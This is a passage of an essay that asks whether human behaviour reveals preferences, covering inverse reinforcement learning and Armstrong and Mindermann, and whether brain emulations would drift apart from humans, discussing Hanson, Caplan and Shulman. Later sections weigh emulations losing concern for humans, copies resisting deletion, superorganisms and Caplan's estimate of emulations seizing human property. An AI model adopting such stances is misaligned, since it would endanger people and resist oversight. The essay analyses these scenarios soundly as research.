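Amin and Singh regard this as a superficial matter of units, like counting money in dollars or cents. They are right about one person's choices, but it matters more when someone has to compare two people. If two patients on the ward both want the only dose of a painkiller, their separate choices can show how each ranks it against sleep or company, but not which of them wants it more. Biological humans make such comparisons all the time, apparently by assuming that other people's scales are roughly like their own.

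### What stays hidden in a fixed world

People learn most of what they know about others by watching how they live in the world as it is, without altering their surroundings. Recent results describe exactly how much this kind of observation can reveal.

Suppose a woman climbs the stairs every morning and finds a café at the top. She may want coffee, or she may enjoy the climb and not care about coffee. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general rule. Take any reward function *r*, attach any number Φ(*s*) to each situation *s*, and define

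*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − *β*E[Φ(*s*′)]

where *β* is the discount and E[Φ(*s*′)] is the average Φ of the situation that comes next. The new function *r*′ produces exactly the same behaviour as *r*. If coffee is worth 1 and *β* is 0.9, setting Φ to −1 at the café and 0 elsewhere takes the whole reward away from the coffee and adds 0.9 to climbing the stairs. The amounts cancel over the trip, so every plan keeps its rank. This ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is", and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to situations and actions that vary continuously. It also leaves open any reward attached to things the person never reaches.

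Watching forty years of mornings in that building would therefore not settle the question, but watching one morning in a building where the stairs lead to a car park might. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when a second environment is enough. Each environment leaves one unknown number per situation, so two environments with *n* situations leave 2*n* unknowns. The observed choices give equations that link these numbers. If the equations determine all but one of them (technically, if their matrix has rank 2*n* − 1), the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant. People who say that behaviour is enough are therefore right to ask for many conditions as well as many observations.

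Rolland and colleagues also found that watching a person in any number of environments will not identify her reward function if part of the world, such as the weather, stays outside her control in all of them. Suppose she loves sunny days for their own sake. Nothing she does brings more of them, so her love of them never affects her choices. Only Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter could get round this, by letting her buy sunny days.

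This gap is larger than the weather example suggests. A widower's grief may change what he does in many ways, but his choices never show how much he would give to have his wife back, because nobody can offer him that. He can say how much, but his words are also behaviour, and an observer who believes them has assumed something about how his wants produce his words.

The people around someone can make her wants hard to infer, just as fixed walls can. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a game in which one player responds to another. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies may be unable to recover the responder's reward function, or even a substitute that predicts her best responses to other opponents. Similarly, watching a couple who always argue in the same way may reveal little about how either would treat someone else.

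These problems need not matter to an observer who only wants to predict behaviour. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that if the observed environments differ in the right way, what the observer learns will carry over to new environments even when the rewards remain partly unknown. So even when a person is perfectly sensible, predicting what they will do is easier than working out what they want.

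All these methods also assume that she chooses sensibly, or at least that her lapses follow a known pattern, such as choosing better options more often than worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that if this assumption is wrong, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be hers.

### Wants and mistakes

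The woman with the fruit switched to the lottery ticket at odds of 1 in 3, and the experimenter concluded that fruit was worth 1/3 to her. But people often misjudge odds. If she treats a 1 in 3 chance as though it were 40%, fruit could be worth 0.4 to her and she would still switch at the same point. He could test her with other gambles, but the results would help only if he assumed she judges some of them correctly.

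Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem extends. They assume that the observer already knows the person's full policy, and so can predict her perfectly, then ask whether he can split that policy into a reward function and a planner. Four women who would make identical choices illustrate the difficulty.

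| What she wants | How she chooses | Fruit, or a 1 in 4 chance of chocolate | Fruit, or a 1 in 2 chance of chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate 1, fruit 1/3, nothing 0 | Takes the best option | Fruit | Chance |
| Chocolate 0, fruit 2/3, nothing 1 | Takes the worst option | Fruit | Chance |
| Cares about no outcome | Follows a fixed rule | Fruit | Chance |
| Wants only to obey that rule | Takes the best option | Fruit | Chance |

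The woman who always takes the option she values least would like to go home with nothing. She values a 1 in 2 chance of chocolate at 0.5 and fruit at 2/3, so she takes the chance. Her choices change when the chance of chocolate is 1 in 3, as they do for the woman who loves chocolate.

Asking her doesn't help, because what she says is part of the policy, and the same unfailing error makes her also say that she loves chocolate. More experiments don't help either, because the policy already covers every experiment anyone could run.

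The general proof is that, for any policy and any reward function, we can define a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Amin and Singh avoid the problem only by assuming that the person takes the best option.

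If the man on the ward takes something for his nausea and then eats, the nurse will conclude that he was afraid of vomiting and had not decided to die. Formally, the same behaviour also fits a man who wants to starve but eats by mistake as soon as his stomach settles. Hardly anyone would take that explanation seriously, and the nurse shouldn't either, but she rules it out because of something she already believed, not because of anything she learned from his eating.

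#### How badly a helper could go wrong

Regret, in this field, is the gap between how well things go by someone's true reward function and how well they could have gone. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. In symbols, for every policy π,

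max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

A simple example shows where the half comes from. A carer must give the woman either fruit or chocolate, and he knows only that the value of each to her is between −1 and 1. At worst, he gives her the one worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a regret of 2. He risks that full regret if he always gives chocolate, but tossing a coin limits his expected regret to at most 1, half as much, and no other method guarantees less.

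Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to an observer who knows someone's behaviour perfectly and wants to help her. Since behaviour excludes no reward function, he can't rule out one under which his help is half as bad as it could be. The bound doesn't give the probability of such a disaster, so it doesn't show that strangers will usually do harm.

### Whether the simplest explanation wins

The obvious reply is that the hypothesis that the woman always errs is absurd, and scientists routinely reject absurd hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose title refers to this reply, measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

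1. Any planner and reward function that fit a policy can generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. So the two together can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Given a program for the policy, a line or two of code turns it into a planner that ignores its input and outputs the policy. Paired with a reward function of zero, this is the woman who cares about nothing, and it is close to the shortest possible pair.
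3. Given a sensible pair, two minus signs turn it into the woman with opposite wants who always errs. That pair is almost exactly as long.
4. A sensible pair contains a great deal of information that the policy doesn't, so it is longer than the pair with no wants.

The first three steps are sound, provided the programming language is one in which these small operations take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language reasonable, and admit that anyone could invent an unreasonable one in which the sensible pair takes a single symbol. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

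The fourth step is much weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. One of their arguments concerns anchoring. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account of these people has to class this effect as a bias, but not their willingness to pay more for nicer chocolate. It also has to specify how strong the bias was for wine and for chocolate, and in each person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the account must be long. They add that philosophers and economists have searched for a very long time without finding a simple rule that separates wants from errors.

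But a long account can still be the shortest one available. If the brain produces behaviour through something like wants and plans, the sensible pair may be the shortest program for that behaviour, and the perverse pairs may be slightly longer because they have to include the sensible one. The argument from past failure is also weak, since physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and nobody takes this as a reason to stop preferring simple laws.

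So simplicity might favour the sensible pair after all, but not by enough to rely on. Suppose the two minus signs add ten bits to the description. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so the hypothesis that the woman always errs becomes about a thousand times less likely. But switching from one programming language to another can easily change the lengths of the descriptions by more than ten bits in either direction.

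Amending the rule doesn't work well either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three perverse women in the table, but not a woman who follows a fixed rule in half of all situations and, in the other half, wants only to obey it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

Simplicity does help once someone has settled how the person chooses, but it can't easily settle that question itself. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a planner, which is a model of how the person chooses, and then narrows down the remaining reward functions by supposing, for example, that only a few things carry any reward.

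### What people assume about each other

Nurses disagree about borderline cases but agree about most of what a patient wants. They rarely argue about whether he secretly wants the opposite of everything he pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann see that this agreement needs explaining, since their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. One might be that people usually move towards what they want. Another might be that if someone bitterly regrets a choice the next morning, having learned nothing new overnight, the choice was probably a mistake.

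An emulation of the ward nurse would inherit them, whether people understand each other by mental simulation or by an unconscious theory. This may be the best argument that having been human matters.

The inheritance would be partly local, though. Joan Miller reported in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. An emulation of a nurse from Leeds would start with that nurse's assumptions, which would work well in Leeds but may work less well elsewhere.

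A stranger might also acquire the assumptions second-hand. A program that has never been human could watch thousands of nurses discuss thousands of patients and learn to predict when they will say that a patient is making a mistake, though it couldn't yet infer that the patient is making one. If someone then gave it the assumption that people are usually right about each other's mistakes, its attributions would start to match the nurses'. As the theorem requires, this assumption doesn't follow from anything the program has observed, but it is short enough for someone to type in.

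The program would struggle where all the nurses are wrong, because it has nothing to correct them with, and where nobody has yet made a judgment. For example, if an emulated patient refused to let technicians pause him overnight, the program might have no earlier judgments to help it decide whether this was a sensible wish or a phobia. The emulated nurse would at least have her own reaction to start from. In familiar cases, then, an outsider needs only modest help to reach the same attributions as a former human. Having been human is a greater advantage in newer cases, but it only provides an initial judgment, which may be wrong.

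#### Whether there is anything to find

A defender of the behavioural view could go further and argue that if the four women would act alike in every possible condition, perhaps nothing makes one description of them true and the others false. "Wants" and "mistakes" would then be a way of organising behaviour that observers choose because it is useful, and an observer who knew the whole policy would have missed nothing.

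This answer is consistent, and it may be right about some cases. But the nurse urges her patient to eat because he is making a mistake, and on this answer he is making one only relative to a description she finds convenient. Few people who want to help someone would be satisfied with that, and they would look for a difference inside him.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker hand as an example. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the kings of clubs and hearts, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is very unlikely, but he has been betting as though he has them, and Alice calls.

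She may want the money and call because she judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and call because she judges from his manner that she will probably lose. The two wants are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half. So inner workings can provide evidence that is missing from the action.

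But they have to be read correctly. Someone reading the code relies on labels such as "chance of winning", which may not accurately describe the numbers beside them, and brains don't have labels. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of a human brain would help, and guessed that he would say no, unless there was also a method for reading beliefs, preferences and biases out of it. Armstrong replied only that he was about to publish something on this issue. The question matters for understanding emulations, because an emulation would be a complete model of a brain but wouldn't come with such a method.

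Armstrong and Mindermann concede that, in practice, anyone who knew Alice could probably watch her in other situations, such as when she already knew Bob's cards, and tell whether love or money motivated her. That judgement would still rely on assumptions, but human observers make so many that they seldom notice them.

Intervening on how people plan does not settle what they want either. Suppose a drug, or an edit to an emulation, corrects every error in a person's planning. The woman who loves chocolate would carry on as before, while the woman who always errs would reverse all her choices. That reversal seems to show that her earlier choices were errors. But a policy covers what people do in every situation, including when someone has drugged or coerced them, and her new choices also fit a story in which she loved chocolate all along and the drug replaced her wants with its maker's. Armstrong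 and Mindermann work through a version of this case and find that behaviour before and after the intervention fits both readings. Even with a perfect record of how an emulation acted before and after an edit, people would therefore have to judge whether technicians had cured it or overridden it.

#### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block raised a related problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its makers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would answer as well as an intelligent person. Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking.

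The woman in the table who cares about nothing and follows a fixed rule is similar to this machine. Block's case is more vivid, and it raises two problems for the behavioural view. An observer who judged the machine by its conversation would credit it with wants and beliefs that it doesn't have. And if the machine were the observer, it could say all the right things about the man on the ward without understanding anything about him.

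The standard reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If there were only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns would need a list of 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything small enough to exist that talks as well as a person must therefore work out its answers somehow. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave in certain ways. He seems to have been right to reject that idea. But the reply seems right about anything people will ever meet, so in practice good performance across a wide range of unexpected conditions remains strong evidence of some kind of thinking.

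Behaviour is weaker evidence about what the thinking is for. A preference for short explanations rules out Block's list, which is extremely long, but not the woman who always errs, because her program is as short as anyone else's.

### The conditions nobody gets to run

We have assumed so far that the observer knows the whole policy. But a real observer sees only one life, in the order it happens, and each test may change the person being tested.

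The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that this can make some facts about even a very simple machine impossible to recover. For example, a box might have a lamp, a red button, a blue button and four internal states. The lamp is lit in state D and dark in A, B and C.

- Red moves A to D, B to A, and C to D.
- Blue moves A to C, B to C, and C to D.
- Either button moves D to B.

The lamp is dark, and someone wants to know which state the box is in. If he presses red and the lamp lights, the box was in A or C, but it is now in D either way, so no later test can tell him which. If he presses blue and the lamp stays dark, the box was in A or B, and is now in C either way. For any two states, some test can tell them apart, but no single test is sure to identify the starting state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a page from the University of Auckland, presents Moore's theorem as a counterpart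 of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both where an electron is and how fast it is moving.

People are a little like this. Asking a friend whether he is still angry may revive his anger or end it, and nobody can then find out what he would have said if asked about his mother instead. But technicians could start a saved emulation twice from the same moment and ask each copy a different question. With two identical boxes, pressing red on one and blue on the other always reveals the starting state.

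Moore also showed that, for any finite series of tests, some other machine would give the same results and still differ on a test that nobody ran. Observers can never test every condition, so they have to guess how someone would behave in the rest, and a shared nature again helps. If a man has lived for fifty years without meeting a large spider, the record of his life contains no evidence about how he would react to one, but most humans, and presumably most emulations of humans, would guess that he would flinch.

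A shared nature helps less with what belongs to one person alone. Suppose the man on the ward remembers that when he was seven, his father made him keep eating until he was sick. He has never told anyone, though perhaps he would if the right person asked. In that case the memory makes a difference to his policy, but nobody could identify it from fifty years of his recorded behaviour. If there is no condition in which he would speak of it or act on it, it makes no difference to his policy either. Such memories may be rare, since most will affect behaviour in some condition, even if only by making him hesitate for half a second before eating.

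An accurate scan of his brain would copy the memory even if nobody knew it was there. Nothing in recordings of his life would require an imitation trained on them to include it. The emulated nurse has no access to the memory either, despite her years on the ward. She can guess from other patients that a grown man who goes rigid at the sight of a full plate may have a reason that predates his operation, but she would have to ask him what it is.

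## The view that emulations would grow apart from humans

People who expect emulations and biological humans to grow apart can grant that the newly emulated nurse, who has lived only a human life so far, understands why a grown man goes rigid at the sight of a full plate. They want to know what she will be like after ten or a hundred years as an emulation, and what her copies will be like after that.

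Hanson gives the fullest account of this view in *The Age of Em*. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that a new emulation would at first be "very recognizably like you", but that experiences no human has would then begin to change its personality and moods. In the book, he assumes that emulations are cheap, that firms compete to use them and that governments regulate them lightly, then applies textbook economics and social science to one topic after another. He puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Nobody has observed any of this, so the causes he describes deserve more attention than the world he derives from them. Most of those causes would still operate, perhaps more weakly, under stricter laws or with fewer emulations.

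### A thousand times faster

An emulation runs faster on more hardware, and Hanson expects the cost to rise in proportion to the speed. His best guess is that the typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed, which balances two pressures. If an emulation runs too slowly, its job changes soon after it finishes training. If it runs too fast, signal delays prevent it from holding a conversation across town. People don't notice delays shorter than their reaction time, about a tenth of a second. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, that limit is a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two emulations have to be within 15 kilometres of each other for a signal to get there and back.

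| Time for a biological human | Time for an emulation at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes |
| One minute | 17 hours |
| An hour's conversation | Six weeks |
| One day | 2.7 years |
| One week | 19 years |
| Two years | 2,000 years |

Hanson thinks the era of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, and he declines to guess what. Biological humans would barely have time to get used to emulations, so the two groups would grow apart almost entirely because the emulations changed.

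An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed can't really talk to a human without slowing down. The consultant who telephoned the exhausted woman changed his plan after hearing four seconds of breathing, which would last over an hour for an emulation at that speed. Hanson assumes that emulations who deal with humans will slow down to do so.

But everyone else keeps running at the usual speed. Suppose the emulated nurse has a biological sister who rings for an hour every Sunday. If the nurse slows down, the call feels like an hour to both of them, but her colleagues live through six weeks in that time. She then lives another 19 years before the next call. When her sister mentions that the plumber still hasn't come, the nurse has to look up which plumber she means. The calls take only 0.6% of the nurse's working time, so she can probably keep taking them, but it is much harder to stay close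 to her sister when so much more happens in her own life between calls.

Differences in speed would also divide emulations from each other. Hanson imagines an emulation who speeds up to visit a fast culture and discovers a new kind of music there. By the time he has slowed down and told his friends, the fast culture has moved on. Biological humans would have this problem with every fast culture, and they could never speed up to visit one.

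### Copies, and copies that end

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan". He expects its members to trust each other more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and to rely on the clan for money, legal protection and political influence. A biological human would not belong to any of these clans.

Copying would also make strangers rare. Hanson points out that an emulation would already know most of the people it met well, because it had dealt with other copies of them. This would make life easier, but it would give the emulation little practice at understanding unfamiliar people. The nurse learned to read frightened patients by meeting thousands of different ones. If she spends a century with copies of the same few hundred colleagues, she may get worse at it.

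Hanson expects most of these copies to be "spurs", which do one task and then end or retire to a very slow speed. His talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* describes an emulated plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. In fact, a thousand copies of him went out every morning to do a two-hour job each, and only one of them carried on to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, although about 99% of the hours that he and his copies lived were spent working.

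Many spur tasks would take an emulation about an hour, which is 3.6 seconds for a human if the emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed. Spurs would do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, so most working emulations would start and finish their tasks before a human could finish saying a sentence to them.

Whether spurs would mind ending is a harder question. Hanson compares a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will stop her remembering it. She could think that she is about to die, since the woman who wakes up tomorrow won't remember any of this, or that she will be fine tomorrow and just won't remember tonight. Hanson predicts that emulations will take the second attitude because it helps them get along in their world, but he doesn't claim that it is philosophically correct. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, doubts his prediction because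 every spur would be a full emulation with its own identity, and sees a large potential source of conflict.

If Hanson is right, emulations and humans would disagree about death. He suggests that humans might "be mocked for their squeamishness" about it. An emulation who had lived for decades with copies who could carry on for her might find it hard to take seriously a patient who was terrified of dying under anaesthetic. She would remember being afraid of death herself, but people who have got over a fear are often impatient with those who still have it. But the patient has no copy to carry on for him, and an emulation could easily understand that his death is therefore different.

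### Who gets copied

Speed and copying change an emulation after it is made. Selection determines which people are emulated, so it can make emulations as a group less like humans overall without changing any individual.

Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the few hundred most productive people. Based on the traits that accompany productivity today, he thinks they would tend to be clever, hard-working, calm, married and religious. They would be as exceptional among ordinary people as Olympic champions or heads of state, and they would know it. Such people, though still human, may not easily understand someone who drinks too much or can't keep a job.

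The economist Bryan Caplan attacks this part of the argument in a hostile review for Econlib (2016). Hanson often reasons that emulations will do something because humans do it and emulations are copies of humans. But he also says that firms will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thinks employers would pick the humblest workaholics they could find, with hardly any personal life, so most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of what happened. The criticism is fair, but if Caplan is right, emulations would be even more distant from ordinary people.

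Hanson accepts part of this view. In the interview with Fitch, he compares the process to domestication, which made dogs more docile than wolves and gave them smaller brains. He thinks farming and then large organisations have done something similar to humans, and that the emulation economy would continue the trend.

Selection would also favour certain attitudes. An emulation who hated making spurs would get less work than one who didn't mind, so fewer people would pay to copy her. After many rounds of copying, almost all emulations would be comfortable with spurs, even if none had ever changed her mind about them.

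### A comfortable life and a short memory

The working day in Hanson's scenario might last 12 hours, but it would take place in a beautiful virtual office. Nobody there has to be hungry or ill. After a century of this, the nurse would know that patients get hungry as she knows that Victorian children swept chimneys. (Caplan doubts that life would be so pleasant, since owners could use hunger and pain as threats. Emulations might then know more about suffering than their owners did.)

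Emulations would also be poor, because copies are cheap to make and competition between them would push wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. Hanson thinks poverty would change their values. In his account, farming societies used religion and social pressure to teach people to value honour, hierarchy and hard work. As people have grown richer over the last few centuries, they have drifted back towards the values of earlier foragers, with more leisure, more travel and looser rules. He expects biological humans, living comfortably on their investments, to keep drifting that way while emulations return to the values of farmers.

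This is probably the weakest of Hanson's causes. Caplan says that income barely correlates with conservatism, and that rich people are more liberal on social issues but more conservative on economic ones. Even if Hanson is right about the past, working 12-hour days in a pleasant virtual office might not affect people the way a bad harvest did.

Later emulations would also remember less of human life, or none of it. Firms would first scan people at the peak of their careers, perhaps around 50. Hanson told Fitch that firms would soon switch to younger people, who could adapt more easily to the new world. Most emulations after that would remember a childhood, perhaps a human one, and then decades as an emulation. Emulations could also raise emulated children, though Hanson expects these to be rare. Someone raised that way could understand the man on the ward only from other people's accounts.

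Hanson expects that emulations who remembered the human era might form a distinct group within their own society, a little like people who remember a war. He thinks each emulation would have a career lasting about a subjective century before younger ones overtook it. Two thousand subjective years would span about 20 such careers in succession.

### Gratitude without respect

Hanson concludes that emulations would regard humans with "gratitude, but not respect". They would be grateful to humans for creating them and the economy they live in. The lack of respect would come from selection and speed. Every day, emulations would see the work of some of the most capable people who ever lived, running a thousand times faster than any human. Faster emulations would have more status than slower ones, and biological humans would always be slow. Hanson compares the slowest emulations, who are mostly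 retired, to ghosts. They would be easy to find, but they would know little about current events and talk mainly about the past.

He says people usually think about their ancestors this way. Someone may be grateful to a great-great-grandmother for crossing an ocean without wanting her medical advice. The comparison is useful, but dead ancestors don't need anything. Biological humans would still be alive and taking up land, and people often find it easier to be grateful to someone who is absent.

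Hanson also compares humans to retired people, whom workers support, or at least leave in peace, although they no longer produce anything. He explains this partly by the legal and financial institutions that both groups depend on, and partly by personal ties, since most workers have a retired parent or friend. The example of the nurse's Sunday calls shows how quickly such ties could weaken, because she would live another century in five weeks of human time. Hanson also admits that workers expect to retire, whereas emulations don't expect to become human. He replies that retired emulations would be vulnerable in much the same ways as humans, so an emulation might want to protect humans to protect its own future.

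Gratitude also depends on how humans behave. Hanson warns that if large parts of the world tried to ban emulations, those who succeeded anyway might feel resentment instead.

Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of deciding to take everything humans owned, the risk would come to about 40% in a single human year. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, or one every ten subjective years at Hanson's typical speed. If each generation lasted 25 subjective years, which is closer to a human generation, there would be 40 a year and the risk would be 18%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, so neither result is a forecast, but the calculation shows that at this speed even quite reliable goodwill might not last long by human standards.

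#### McCluskey's doubt

Peter McCluskey, who has also reviewed Hanson's book, raised a related worry in an August 2016 comment on a post by Caplan. Caplan had argued that human owners would keep emulations as docile slaves. McCluskey replied that an owner who checked on ordinary emulated workers once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Top emulated managers would run faster still and might do millennia of work between checks. He expected managers to treat their emulated staff with empathy, for the same reason human managers do with theirs, but thought it "less clear" whether they would act as if they had empathy for humans.

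McCluskey meant kind treatment, which is closer to sympathy than to accurate understanding. He gave no argument for the doubt, but one is easy to supply. Managers have to keep their staff willing to work and see every day what happens when they fail, but they wouldn't need any work from biological humans. If a manager ran a million times faster than a biological human and offended one on Monday, the manager would live through about 2,700 years before the human complained on Tuesday.

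### Shulman's superorganisms

In the scenarios described so far, each emulation has its own interests, even if it trusts its clan. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition could instead produce superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

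Shulman's argument begins with tiredness, which makes people work much better at some hours than at others. A firm could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy for each short task and delete that copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times, but only if the copies agreed to deletion, because a worker who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

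Training would work in a similar way. A firm could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, choose the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also test the copies' loyalty in staged situations. It would then delete every copy after a short period of work, before experience could change its values, and replace it with a new one from the same saved file.

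In a market where wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for that hardware. Emulations who refused to live this way could no longer pay for the hardware they needed to exist. The nurse's Sunday calls take 0.6% of her time, and she might be able to keep making them in Hanson's world but not in Shulman's.

Shulman doesn't think this requires a new kind of person. A soldier who would die once for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies of her could carry on her life. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have reason to encourage loyalty among them. If she is about to become two copies and cares about both equally, she will want each to care about the other.

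Such a group could be very dangerous to its neighbours. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would find that prospect unbearable, but a superorganism could rebuild the hardware and restart the copies, so the losses would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions.

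He also worries that competition would push firms to adopt any change to an emulation that raised output, even if it risked insanity or changed the emulation's values. This could produce a population with "quite inhuman values". He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns that competition among emulations could eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom calls one such scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers".

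But resetting copies would also stop their values from drifting. If the original cared about biological humans, so would a billion short-lived copies, for as long as the group used the same file. This is why Shulman hopes that people could shape the first emulations through careful selection and testing, before competition took over. The outcome would then depend heavily on whom they scanned first.

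In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply posted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that copies of the same highly trained worker would find it a little easier to coordinate, but he doubts that this would extend to a whole civilisation. Shared values tend to be strong within one brain or a small team and much weaker across a nation, which suggests that they are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies also adapt to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A single all-purpose template would do each job worse than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits anyway, since an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anyone started it.

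His point about scale seems right, and it makes a single giant superorganism less likely. But it is less reassuring for biological humans, because emulations could stop caring about them as easily if they were devoted to a thousand medium-sized groups as if they were devoted to one enormous group.

### Reasons to expect less distance

Hanson himself gives some of the best arguments against extreme drift. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, so they couldn't simply remove a capacity such as pity and leave everything else intact. Hanson expects small adjustments, perhaps a weaker interest in art, sex or parenting, and thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, including those that people use to deal with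 each other.

Critics question how long this ignorance would last. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, McCluskey counts it among the assumptions he finds most uncertain. Anna Salamon, describing joint work with Shulman, goes further in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* and calls emulation "not a stable resting point". Ignorance also wouldn't prevent selection. People bred wolves into dogs without knowing anything about genes, and the firms Shulman describes could breed loyal workers with as little understanding. Even if emulations kept their social skills, they could use them almost entirely with each other.

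History gives some reason to think that emulations and humans could still understand each other. Hanson says that emulations' lives would differ from modern human lives about as much as modern lives differ from those of farmers and foragers. That is a big difference, but people today can still recognise the jealousy and money worries in the letters of past farmers. Caplan thinks Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. He finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as modern ones and sees "a largely constant human nature" across the centuries.

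Caplan's impression is weak evidence on its own, because a character can seem believable to a reader who has misunderstood him, and no ancient Roman can correct the mistake. The people who left books were also unusually educated. Emulations would have better sources, because they could ask living humans what they meant, provided that some emulations were willing to slow down and listen.

Running slowly would be cheap, because an emulation at human speed would need about a thousandth of the hardware of a typical one. Retired emulations, with no job to keep up with, might choose to live at roughly that speed. They could experience time at the same pace as humans and understand their references to everyday events. But Hanson compares these slow emulations to ghosts, so the ones who understood humans best might have little influence over other emulations.

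### Losing understanding and losing concern

Emulations that grew apart from humans could stop understanding them, stop caring about them, or both. They might still care about humans after they stopped understanding them, and the reverse is just as possible.

Living without hunger or illness, or growing up without human memories, mainly threatens an emulation's understanding of humans. Neither gives it a reason to wish them harm, and people often care deeply about animals whose experiences they can barely imagine. Dealing only with familiar copies also threatens understanding, because the emulation gets no practice at understanding strangers.

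Clans and superorganisms mainly threaten emulations' concern for humans, because they give an emulation a closer group to be loyal to. Selection can reduce both concern for humans and understanding of them, but in Hanson's scenario the greater danger is to concern, because employers may well prefer workers who don't take time off for humans but have no reason to prefer workers who misunderstand them. The charity 80,000 Hours similarly warns that human motives might not survive in a "weird, alien digital environment". Short-lived copies could also weaken concern if emulations came to treat endings as routine and forgot that a biological human has no other copy. Speed threatens both understanding and concern, because fast emulations would experience so much time between conversations with humans that they could forget what humans are like and stop missing them.

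Understanding would be much easier to recover than social position. Hanson expects emulations to keep saved copies of themselves, so somebody could keep a copy of the nurse from her first morning. By the end of the era, after 2,000 years of subjective time for emulations, only two years would have passed for biological humans. If somebody wanted to start the copy then, she would remember hospital food and her sister's voice, and would be about as out of date as a woman back from two years abroad.

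## The view that emulations would have no experience to understand with

The nurse's saved copy would say that she remembered her sister's voice. People who hold the last of the four views think she might say this without experiencing anything, though they can accept that the emulation talks and works exactly as the nurse did. They call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache, "qualia". Nobody has a test for consciousness that both sides accept, so most of the evidence consists of thought experiments.

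### Simulating a mind and producing one

Simulating a hurricane doesn't produce wind or rain. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that simulating a mind doesn't produce a mind either. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in messages in Chinese, and the man follows the book to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

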